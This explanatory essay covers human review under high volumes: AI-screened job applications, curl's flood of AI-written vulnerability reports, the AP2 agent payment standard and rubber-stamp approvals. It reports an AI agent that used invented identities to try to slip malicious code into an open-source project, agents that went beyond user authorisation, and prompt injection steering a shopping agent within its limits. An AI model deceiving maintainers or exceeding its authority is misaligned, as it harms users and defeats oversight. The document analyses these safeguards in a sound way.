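Many employers were screening applications with software before language models arrived. *Hidden Workers*, a study by Accenture and Harvard Business School based on surveys from the early pandemic years, found that 63% of employers in the US, UK and Germany used recruitment software (75% in the US alone). Of those, over 90% used it to filter or rank candidates at the first stage. For middle-skilled jobs, 48% filtered candidates on employment gaps of more than six months, whatever the reason for the gap. The study describes such software as built to minimise the time and money recruiters spend. AI-written applications came too late to have caused the first wave of automated screening, and these savings are the better explanation.

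The surge in applications may still have led employers to automate more. People used to conduct interviews, but Greenhouse reported in 2026 that 63% of US job seekers had been interviewed by an AI system. However, employers and applicants adopted AI over the same few years, and there is no comparison group of employers whose applicant numbers stayed flat.

Software that ranks applications can leave many of them unread without rejecting any. If a recruiter reads the top 50 of 244 applications and then stops, nobody has reviewed the other 194. Black Enterprise cites a study in which 23 of 25 US recruiters (92%) said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for content or format, although the systems could rank them. Shapero says the same of LinkedIn's hiring assistant. A consultant quoted in Deccan Herald's *Is AI bringing back a human touch to recruitment?* describes AI narrowing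 1,000 applications to around 100 by keyword. In the Axios article, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified people.

Applicants respond to worse odds by applying more often. If every application had the same independent chance of success, an applicant would need 69 applications for a 50% chance of getting a job at odds of 1 in 100, and about 201 at odds of 1 in 291. Each extra application lowers everyone else's odds and gives employers another reason to filter. Burleigh describes this as a feedback loop, which makes it hard to tell which side started it.

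Employers also lose applicants when they remove people from hiring. According to the Axios article, 38% of applicants had dropped out of a hiring process because it included an AI interview. Employers may not notice, because hundreds of applicants still remain.

### Less to learn from reading

Reviewers also learn less from an application when it takes little effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

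Before language models spread, a closely tailored proposal was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Raising a proposal's tailoring by one standard deviation improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs priced from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to involve less effort.

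Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with the written signal removed. Employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which slightly more than offset the weaker hires and left employers less than 1% better off. If real markets behave this way, employers have little reason to pay for a better signal, and able applicants bear most of the loss. The simulation assumes the extreme case in which proposals carry no information, and it covers one-off coding jobs, which differ from permanent posts.

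A second study of the same platform, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), found similar results when it compared workers who had access to the AI writing tool with workers who did not. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. Work histories may be a poor substitute for letters, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

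Readers now catch a smaller share of bad hires, which is one of the terms in the earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile. Even an employer with unlimited time would therefore have less reason to read every letter.

### The curl project's inbox

Software projects are flooded with a different kind of submission. curl, a free program and code library for transferring data between computers, is installed on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, leads the volunteers and paid developers who maintain it. Until early 2026, the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit).

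In September 2025, Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* described a seven-person curl security team that received three or four reports a week. Assessing each one took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several members. By then, language models had made it easy to write a convincing false report. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one in which the faulty function, the crash and the test session were all invented. In an earlier talk, Stenberg estimated that 30 to 70% of submissions were such "slop", but said the exact rate was hard to assess. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

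Submissions dropped at first (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* email, 12 February 2026), then rose well above the old level. By May, Stenberg counted more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate (post quoted in Willison, *26th May 2026*, 2026). For a time in October, about ten arrived each day (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* email, 24 October 2026).

Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the false reports have been practically gone since the spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI to some extent. Ending the payments may have helped, but better models probably mattered more. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of a post by Stenberg, mentions a poll in which dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same change.

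A true report can take more work than a false one, but suppose each takes one person a day. Four reports a week would use four of the 35 working days that seven people have in a week. Ten reports a day, seven days a week, would need 70 working days, twice what the team could supply if it did nothing else.

The counts below come from daily.dev's summary, Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails of 11 April and 21 November 2026, and Stenberg (2026), which discusses a batch of findings from Anthropic's scan of curl's code.

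| Reports | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | – | 15–16% |
| One week in April | 7 | 1 |
| Anthropic's findings, November | 45 | 5 (11%) |
| One week in November | 8 | 0 |

Most of the unconfirmed reports described real bugs. Of Anthropic's 45 findings, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Earlier in the year, about 43% of all reports had described ordinary bugs. AI tools find real defects but are poor at judging which ones endanger users, and making that judgment is what takes reviewers' time.

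Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because real flaws would then stay open to attackers. Refusing reports of minor flaws doesn't work either. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that a reporter can appeal under the CVE programme, which gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, and somebody else will issue the number.

Large companies seem more likely to skip the work. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close or postpone vulnerability findings without fully verifying them, which the teams blame on lack of time. It may be reasonable to postpone some findings, but teams can't know which ones without checking them.

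### Four responses to the flood

| Response | Example | Effect on human review |
|---|---|---|
| Automate the screening | Software that ranks job applicants | People read only what the software puts near the top |
| Charge or verify the sender | curl's question about AI use | People still judge every report |
| Limit submissions | curl's cap on open patches | People still judge every patch, at their own pace |
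| Close the channel | curl's month without reports | Review stops, then resumes with the same people |

Automated screening suits hiring because an employer needs only one good candidate and can tolerate missing several others. But a security team that misses one serious flaw leaves every user exposed. The curl maintainers run AI tools over the project's code but still assess the reports themselves.

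Verifying the sender has worked badly so far. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl began requiring reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Verification can also shut out honest people. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they mistook for AI.

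A fee would be harder to dodge. At $1 an application, someone who sends 45 a month would pay $45, and someone whose software sends 5,000 would pay $5,000. The fee would discourage people from applying for jobs they have little chance of getting. But it would not restore the signal that Galdin and Silbert describe, which depended on able workers finding it easier to write a good proposal, because the fee would be the same regardless of ability. It would also be hardest on people without work.

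curl's limit on patches (proposed changes to the code) ties the inflow to the speed of review. Since October 2026 each contributor may have only two open at once, with or without AI, so a third must wait until the maintainers have dealt with one of the others. A hundred contributors can therefore have at most 200 patches waiting, however fast their software writes. New accounts could get round the rule, as they got round the bans.

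By reading submissions, maintainers also protect against deliberate harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent under test had used invented identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. Mint's *Why guardrails and constitutions aren't enough to stop rogue AI* reports that the human maintainer refused the code, and NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that a student had publicly warned about it.

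Closing the reporting channel gave curl's team a rest but did not reduce the flow of reports. The project accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, though customers with paid contracts could still get support, according to Security.NL's *Curl accepteert een maand lang geen meldingen van beveiligingslekken*. Stenberg remarked that attackers were probably not taking a holiday. By mid-October the project was publishing 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 16 October 2026.

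curl has since tried to find more reviewers. From 26 October it has asked people to report low and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, so this covers nearly all the work. Attackers can also read the reports before a fix is ready, and Stenberg accepts that risk for the less serious flaws only.

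By 21 November the project had merged code from over 200 people that year, a record, and Stenberg was spending more of his own time reviewing their patches. Many of those contributors use AI tools too. The new helpers do some of the team's assessment and repair work, but they also add patches that an experienced maintainer has to read.

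## Payments by AI agents with and without a person present

A shopper who uses an AI agent has the fast software on their own side, and the human check that may disappear is their own approval of the purchase. Agents in Anthropic's marketplace made deals without that approval, and one person ended up with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned. Payment companies are now writing standards for purchases that an agent makes by itself. One such standard is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2 lets a user approve either the exact purchase or only the conditions for it. Both kinds of approval are recorded as mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised the agent to buy and pay.

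### Five roles

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the work of a purchase into five roles.

| Role | Task | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods, assembles the order and makes the purchase | An AI assistant |
| Credential provider | Holds the user's payment details and releases them for a purchase | A digital wallet |
| Merchant | Sells the goods and signs the basket | An online shop |
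| Merchant payment processor | Takes the payment for the merchant | A card-processing firm |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what they are approving and collects their consent | A screen in a wallet or banking app |

One company may fill several or all five of these roles. A language model may handle communication for any of them except the trusted surface, which has to run on ordinary software that behaves the same way every time.

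AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or message makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker. A model that ran the consent screen could show the user a $60 pair of shoes while collecting a signature for a $600 order. All five roles must also carry out their checks in ordinary code, even where a model handles the conversation, so that the checks don't depend on a model.

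The screen guarantees only that users sign what they see. The shopping agent drafts the content, so if it has misunderstood the request, the screen will show the wrong item and the user has to notice the mistake.

### A signed basket and two mandates

When the agent is ready to buy, the shop sends it a basket that lists the goods and the total and carries the shop's digital signature. Software then computes a hash of the signed basket. The hash is a short string that changes if anything in the basket changes.

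The agent then needs two mandates. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and contains the signed basket and its hash. The payment mandate goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. It contains the same hash along with the payee, the amount and the card. Because the hash appears in both, a thief cannot use an approval for shoes to pay for a television, and an investigator can later match the payment to the goods.

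The payment mandate does not list the goods, which keeps them private from the companies that handle the money. Someone could still try to identify the goods by guessing likely baskets and comparing hashes, so the standard requires the shop to use a signature type with a random element.

### One pair of shoes, with the user present

Suppose a user wants to buy running shoes for under $120 within a day. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the steps for a user who is available to approve the purchase.

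1. The agent searches several shops and chooses a pair for $104 plus $8 delivery.
2. The shop sends a signed basket with a total of $112.
3. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the user the basket and the card. The user confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and releases a token, a substitute for the card number that is valid only for this purchase.
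6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the hash matches its latest version of the basket and asks its processor to take the payment.
7. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The processor and the shop then send back signed receipts.

The $120 limit doesn't appear in any of these records, because the user sees $112 and decides whether to buy. The agent waits for that decision, so a human is in the loop.

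A slow reply from the user does the shop little harm, because the shop never has to honour an old price. If the user replies after six hours and the price has changed, the old hash no longer matches, and the agent has to ask for a new basket and a new approval. By then, the user may have missed the lower price. According to AP2's specification, a user who approves the exact basket could often use an ordinary online checkout instead, so most of the new mechanisms are for users who are away.

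### The same shoes, with the user absent

A user who will be away signs open mandates, which set conditions for a purchase. The agent later signs closed mandates, which name the exact purchase. The user's request has to be in a form that software can check.

| What the user wants | What the open mandates contain |
|---|---|
| Running shoes in my size | A list of acceptable product codes, quantity one |
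| From a shop I trust | A list of allowed shops |
| Under $120 | A maximum payment of 11,999 cents |
| Within a day | An expiry time 24 hours after signing |
| Only my agent may use this | The agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signature |

The $120 maximum applies to the whole payment, so the wallet would refuse a $115 pair with $8 delivery. The documentation defines the maximum in cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a developer wrote 12,000 to mean cents and a wallet read it as dollars, the agent could spend up to $12,000.

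Most of the user's work goes into the first line of the table, because AP2 identifies goods by product code and somebody has to decide which models, colours and sizes are acceptable. If the request is too vague to identify a particular product, the shop can require the user to come back and confirm.

The user signs the open mandates on the trusted surface and goes to bed. At 3 a.m. one of the listed shops cuts the price of a listed pair from $135 to $110. The agent requests a signed basket, which comes to $118 with delivery, and signs both closed mandates with its own key. It sends the open and closed versions together so each recipient can compare the purchase with the user's conditions.

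| Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|
| Wallet and, where involved, card network | The signatures are valid, the agent's key is the one the user approved, the payee is on the list, and $118 is within the limit |
| Shop | The hash matches its latest basket, and the shop and product code are on the user's lists |
| Payment processor | The token belongs to this basket |

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. The sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour, and the agent signs the final basket 19 seconds after the user's mandate is created. A user could easily wait 19 seconds to approve the basket, but the sample data is invented, so it is weak evidence of how long real purchases take.

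This is an example of setting limits in advance and sending exceptions to a person. If a shop or wallet can't confirm that a purchase meets a condition, it refuses the purchase and returns an error. The agent can then ask the user to approve the exact basket.

The record of the user's consent may be weaker than it looks. Under one of AP2's two arrangements, the user signs with their own credential. Under the other, the agent's provider collects the user's consent on its own screen and then signs. Shops and wallets then rely on the word of the provider, which has an interest in the outcome of any dispute over its agent's mistakes.

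### Errors that pass every check

| Error | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The total comes to $125 | The user can refuse | The wallet refuses |
| A thief uses the mandate for a different basket | Software refuses | Software refuses |
| The agent picks a size outside the user's list | The user may notice | The shop refuses |
| The list itself contains the wrong size | The user may notice at checkout | Nobody catches it |
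| The user already owns the shoes | The user can refuse | Nobody catches it |
| Another shop sells the same pair for $90 | The user notices only by looking | Nobody catches it |
| The user changes their mind after an hour | The user can refuse | The purchase goes ahead unless the user cancels the mandate in time |
| The agent orders a pair from each of two shops | The user would have to approve both | The agent's own software should prevent it, and the wallet may |

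Software enforces limits and compares product codes better than a tired shopper does. A person is better at catching errors that depend on something outside the mandate, such as what is already in the cupboard. A snowboard bought by mistake could pass every software check if the mandate listed snowboards.

AP2's documentation says these checks strictly limit the worst-case damage from a manipulated agent. They do limit the loss, but an attacker can still influence any choice within that limit. Text hidden in a product listing could lead the agent to buy the worst pair on the list for $119.99, and both the wallet and the shop would accept the order.

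AP2's protection against duplicate orders depends partly on the agent's side behaving properly. The agent is not allowed to use the same open mandate for another purchase until it has a signed rejection of the first. The software that enforces this rule must be separate from the language model. Wallets, card networks and processors are allowed, but not required, to reject duplicates.

Knowing a buyer's maximum would help a shop set its price. The shop normally doesn't see the $120 limit, which is in the payment mandate. But a shop may act as its own payment processor, and could then see the limit when it checks the payment. It has already signed the basket by then, so the limit would only help it price the buyer's next order.

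### Card companies and standards bodies

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which replace passwords with a key stored on the user's device. In April, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two streams of work. A new technical group on authentication for agents has chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The existing payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing the specifications for purchases. None of the chairs or vice-chairs is from a consumer organisation, although consumers will depend on the result.

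The payments group is also working from Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. The FIDO Alliance describes it as a single tamper-resistant record linking the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how users give and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises the evidence of that consent. When the consumer is present, the record shows that they approved the basket. When the consumer is absent, it gives the shop enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to the payments news site The Paypers.

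Verifiable Intent has the same limit as AP2 with vague requests. According to its project description, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, software can enforce numerical conditions, while descriptive fields only provide context. A user buying shoes can enter "comfortable" as a condition, but no shop or wallet will refuse the purchase if the shoes are uncomfortable.

Neither standard fully handles spending limits that apply over time. Suppose a user lets an agent spend $100 a month on pet food, and it places three orders of $45 at three shops. Each order is under $100, so only a party that adds them up will see that the $135 total exceeds the limit. A single wallet could do this, but if the user has allowed cards from two wallets, each would need a record of what the other had paid. AP2's budget condition requires somebody to track the running total but doesn't provide a shared place to keep it.

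EMVCo (2026), which maintains the technical specifications for card payments, proposed a solution called "Intent Services" in a draft framework on 1 September. These services would let shops, card issuers and others register what a consumer has authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo says recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need them. Six card networks, including American Express, Mastercard and Visa, own EMVCo, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. Public comments closed on 30 September. Nobody has to adopt the proposal yet, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*.

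### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but doesn't settle them. Its documentation leaves liability to the payment networks, and the details of dispute resolution, including how long to keep the records, are outside the scope of its specification.

American Express has gone further than most by promising to cover some losses itself, under a plan announced in April to protect cardholders from charges caused by an AI agent's error. In October it published a framework for recording the customer's instructions. The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains that the card issuer would receive those instructions before the agent buys and could check the purchase against them. The framework has no live integrations yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026).

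The planned protection applies only if the agent is registered and has sent American Express the customer's authenticated instructions, and if the customer has first tried to return the goods where possible. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, and the company gives "best" and "really nice" as examples.

That exclusion removes much of the protection's practical value. If the user set a clear limit and the agent broke it, software should have blocked the purchase before any money moved. If the purchase was within the limits but disappointing, the claim will often rest on a subjective judgement. The protection should help most when the instruction was clear but no software checked it, for example if the user asked for waterproof shoes and the agent bought canvas ones. It also doesn't help the buyer of the second snowboard, whose agent broke no instruction.

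Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer who starts an electronic payment generally has to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with their own phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the proof must also apply to a specific amount and payee. The glossary in AP2's documentation calls this "dynamic linking" and says it ensures that the payer explicitly consents to both.

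Approving a $112 basket from one shop fits this rule well. A user who signs open mandates, however, proves their identity when the amount could still be anything up to $119.99 and the payee any shop on a list. Naming one shop and treating the maximum as the amount might come closer to the rule, but the agent could no longer shop around. The purchase could also be treated like a subscription charge, where the customer proves their identity once and the seller starts the later payments, but here the buyer's own agent starts the payment. The standards do not settle whether the law accepts this kind of approval, since a valid signature proves only what the user approved.

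### Preparing a payment and releasing it

Many consumers would accept an agent that shops but not one that pays. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let AI agents search for and compare products, and 37% would let them authorise payments. In an August survey by the payments company NMI, cited by ABC Money, 60% of respondents worried about overspending and 58% about an agent buying the wrong item. A spending limit directly addresses overspending, but a list of product codes only partly addresses wrong purchases. People may behave differently once agents are common. After a week in which Anthropic's marketplace had mostly worked, almost half of the participants said they would pay for such a service, but they were volunteers at an AI company.

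Some businesses also separate preparing a payment from making it. Coupa, which sells software for managing company spending, has an AI agent that groups approved invoices into batches for payment. Coupa (2026) reports that the agent autonomously ran 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production. A person or a separate system must approve the release before any money moves, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

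On these figures, that checkpoint is worth keeping. The average payment was about $8,400. A person spending one minute on each could check all 2,395 in about 40 hours. At $30 an hour, that costs $1,200, or 0.006% of the total paid. If a wrong payment loses the full amount, the review covers its cost by catching one wrong payment in about 16,800. Suppliers who have agreed to wait weeks for their money won't notice a delay of an hour.

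A firm can save money by having AI prepare payments while keeping the final approval. Coupa says that one company saved $2,000 in staff costs this way in a week, using about $27 in AI credits. The approval may still become a formality, and some customers may have no person approving payments at all, since a separate system can do it.

### Why the user is away

AP2's documentation gives two examples of purchases without the user present, and the user is absent for a different reason in each. In one, the user asks the agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user is absent because the price may drop next week or in the middle of the night and watching it would be inconvenient, not because a fast seller or rival buyer leaves no time for review. The agent could message the user when the price drops and wait an hour for approval, but the offer might end or the shoes might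 sell out in that time.

The other example is an order to buy two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. If rival buyers also use software, the best seats may be gone within seconds, and a user who takes five minutes to approve them will get worse seats or none. The strong form of the claim describes this pressure, which comes from other buyers, since the venue will sell to anyone. If the venue collected requests for a day and then held a lottery, the user would have time to approve the seats.

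The standards work mostly describes the first kind of absence. Kaushik says that users may consent in advance to a purchase that may happen later, and does not mention sellers who refuse to wait. EMVCo's account of its work describes a consumer who sets limits and may be absent when the payment goes through. The evidence so far suggests that convenience is the main reason for removing the user's approval, although the ticket example shows where speed could matter. Card networks could test this with their own records. If competition is the reason users are absent, the same customers should be absent more often when they buy goods that sell out quickly than when they buy goods in steady supply.

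A shop can also bring the user back into a purchase by requiring them to confirm the exact basket, and a card issuer can do so by asking them to prove their identity again. But shops may lose money by asking. Suppose a shop earns $30 on a pair of shoes and loses one sale in five because the buyer doesn't respond. Asking then costs the shop an average of $6 per order. If it prevents one return in every ten orders, and a return costs $25, it saves only $2.50 per order.

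Competition would further discourage sellers from asking for confirmation, because an agent may go to another shop that doesn't ask. The agents in the simulated market usually took the first proposal they received, and a request for confirmation takes longer to settle than a signed basket. Sellers could therefore end the buyer's checkpoint by competing to make buying easy, even if none of them set a deadline.

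### Payments too small to approve

Some payments are too small to be worth a person's attention. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, gives the example of an agent that buys data from a website piece by piece. x402 is an open standard for such payments, named after the web's long-unused error code 402, "Payment Required". When the agent requests a page, the website replies with the code, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token whose value follows a currency such as the dollar), and repeats its request with the payment attached. The website then sends the page. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase that uses x402 with the user absent.

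As with advertising impressions, human review of a one-cent payment would cost too much even if the website were willing to wait. A ten-second approval would cost about 8 cents in wages, eight times the payment. Review would also be too slow, because an agent that reads 1,000 pages for one answer would need almost three hours of approvals.

A budget is far cheaper to approve than each payment separately. If a user takes a minute to approve a $10 budget for 1,000 one-cent payments, the approval costs 50 cents of the user's time, or a twentieth of a cent per payment. The user can lose at most $10, provided that something outside the agent counts the payments. A budget does not ensure that each page is worth a cent, and the user can only find out after paying. Since the payer ordinarily can't reverse a stablecoin payment, the user can then only change the limit or the list of websites.

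Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June for such payments. Mastercard (2026) envisions agents trading with each other continuously at machine speed, in chains of transactions, some of them very small. According to The Paypers, businesses give each agent an identity and set spending limits that software enforces. In a pilot in Singapore with the payments company Ant International, an agent bought digital services within limits that a business had set. According to The Paypers, the same announcement covered a live consumer purchase under Verifiable Intent, in which an agent bought a cup of coffee.

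One budget approval may cover many separate decisions. With a $10 budget and a price of one cent a page, an agent can make up to 1,000 purchases. A company that gave 5,000 agents the same budget every day would authorise up to 5 million purchases a day, worth $50,000 in all. At a minute per record, reading one in a thousand would take more than 80 hours of work a day, so the company would have to group the purchases by website and look at the totals.

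## Reviewers who remain but no longer review

The queue formula doesn't account for reviewers keeping up by spending less time on each item. A reviewer who receives 3,000 items an hour has 1.2 seconds for each, which is enough to click a button but not to read the item. The firm still has a human checkpoint, but the reviewer no longer judges what they approve.

This outcome is hard to see from outside because the records show a name and a time for every decision, just as they would after careful review. Customers and regulators may therefore rely on a check that nobody makes. A firm that openly removes the checkpoint at least has a reason to install other controls.

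### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to company documents. One doctor denied about 60,000 requests in a single month.

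Consumer Action (2023) describes how software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor quoted in *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's) said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Insurance rules already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejected it on medical grounds, and on paper a doctor had done so.

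Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica that the system, PxDx, speeds up payment for certain routine screenings. A former official who helped conceive it said the team had thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that Cigna's legal department approved it.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours and cost $12.50 a case, if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour. The tests and treatments typically cost a few hundred dollars. If a wrong denial costs a patient $300, reading the files would be worthwhile overall if it prevented one wrong denial in every 24 cases. But a firm that follows the earlier rule counts only its own losses when deciding whether to pay for a reviewer, and a wrong denial costs the insurer little unless the patient appeals. Former employees said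 Cigna knew that many patients would pay the bill to avoid the trouble of appealing.

The case does not support the claim about fast counterparties. The patients could not hurry Cigna, and Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade before the report. Cost and weak incentives better explain the lack of review.

Six members of Cigna-run health plans sued the company in July 2023, according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge let some of them go forward with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes this to Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. The judge dismissed the claims for the denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend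 them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) recorded that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The court has not yet decided whether a signature after 1.2 seconds counts as a doctor's evaluation.

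### California's answer

California responded to automated denials with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. Under the Act, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software to help, and the Act's rules on this cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would matter little whether PxDx is an algorithm.

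A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would break this law, because nobody can consider 50 medical histories in that time. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, and a signed denial looks the same whether or not the doctor read the file. A regulator would need the insurer's time records to tell the difference. The Act also doesn't cover employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law shields from state insurance rules. A 2025 Arizona law is more explicit about the doctor's part. It requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgment. There is little public evidence yet on whether either law has lengthened reviews or reduced wrongful denials.

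### Why people who look still miss errors

Reviewers who do open the file can also fail to judge it. One cause is automation bias. In a study that Dratsch and colleagues published in Radiology in 2023, 27 radiologists classified mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. A reviewer who sees the software's answer first is therefore not an independent check on it.

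Approval fatigue instead comes from the number of requests. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

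Anthropic also showed the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action in the user's place. The published totals break down as follows.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the software let through, so a person like them reviewing commands after the software would have caught about 5% of what it missed.

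The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may take more care with a real project. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default in August. The company was more cautious when it introduced the feature. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It adds that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

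Loss of skill takes longer to appear and is harder to measure. Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres started using AI to spot growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it happened to experienced doctors within months.

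### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This suggests that many of them approve by reflex, but the rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in a hundred were dangerous. The planted commands are much better evidence, because reviewers should have refused every one of them.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. A plan comes up once, covers many steps and concerns what the user wants, while a permission request may be one of dozens in an afternoon. This supports the weak form of the claim, since people seem to judge better when they make fewer, larger decisions. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the 39% isn't evidence that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Mitchell and colleagues cite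 research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

With experience, people also shift from approving an agent's actions one by one toward monitoring it and stepping in when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share is over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

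Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons people give for interrupting only partly fit that interpretation. The most common, at 32%, is to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happen because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching is practical for the median turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but much less so for the longest turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Supervision is also less common on harder work. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

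Most of this has little to do with a fast counterparty. The agent works for the person who supervises it, and no buyer or bidder withdraws an offer while that person reads a command. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes, although keener users may have adopted it first. Saving time and avoiding interruptions are enough to explain why users review less. Rivalry between software firms could add pressure, but these data don't measure it.

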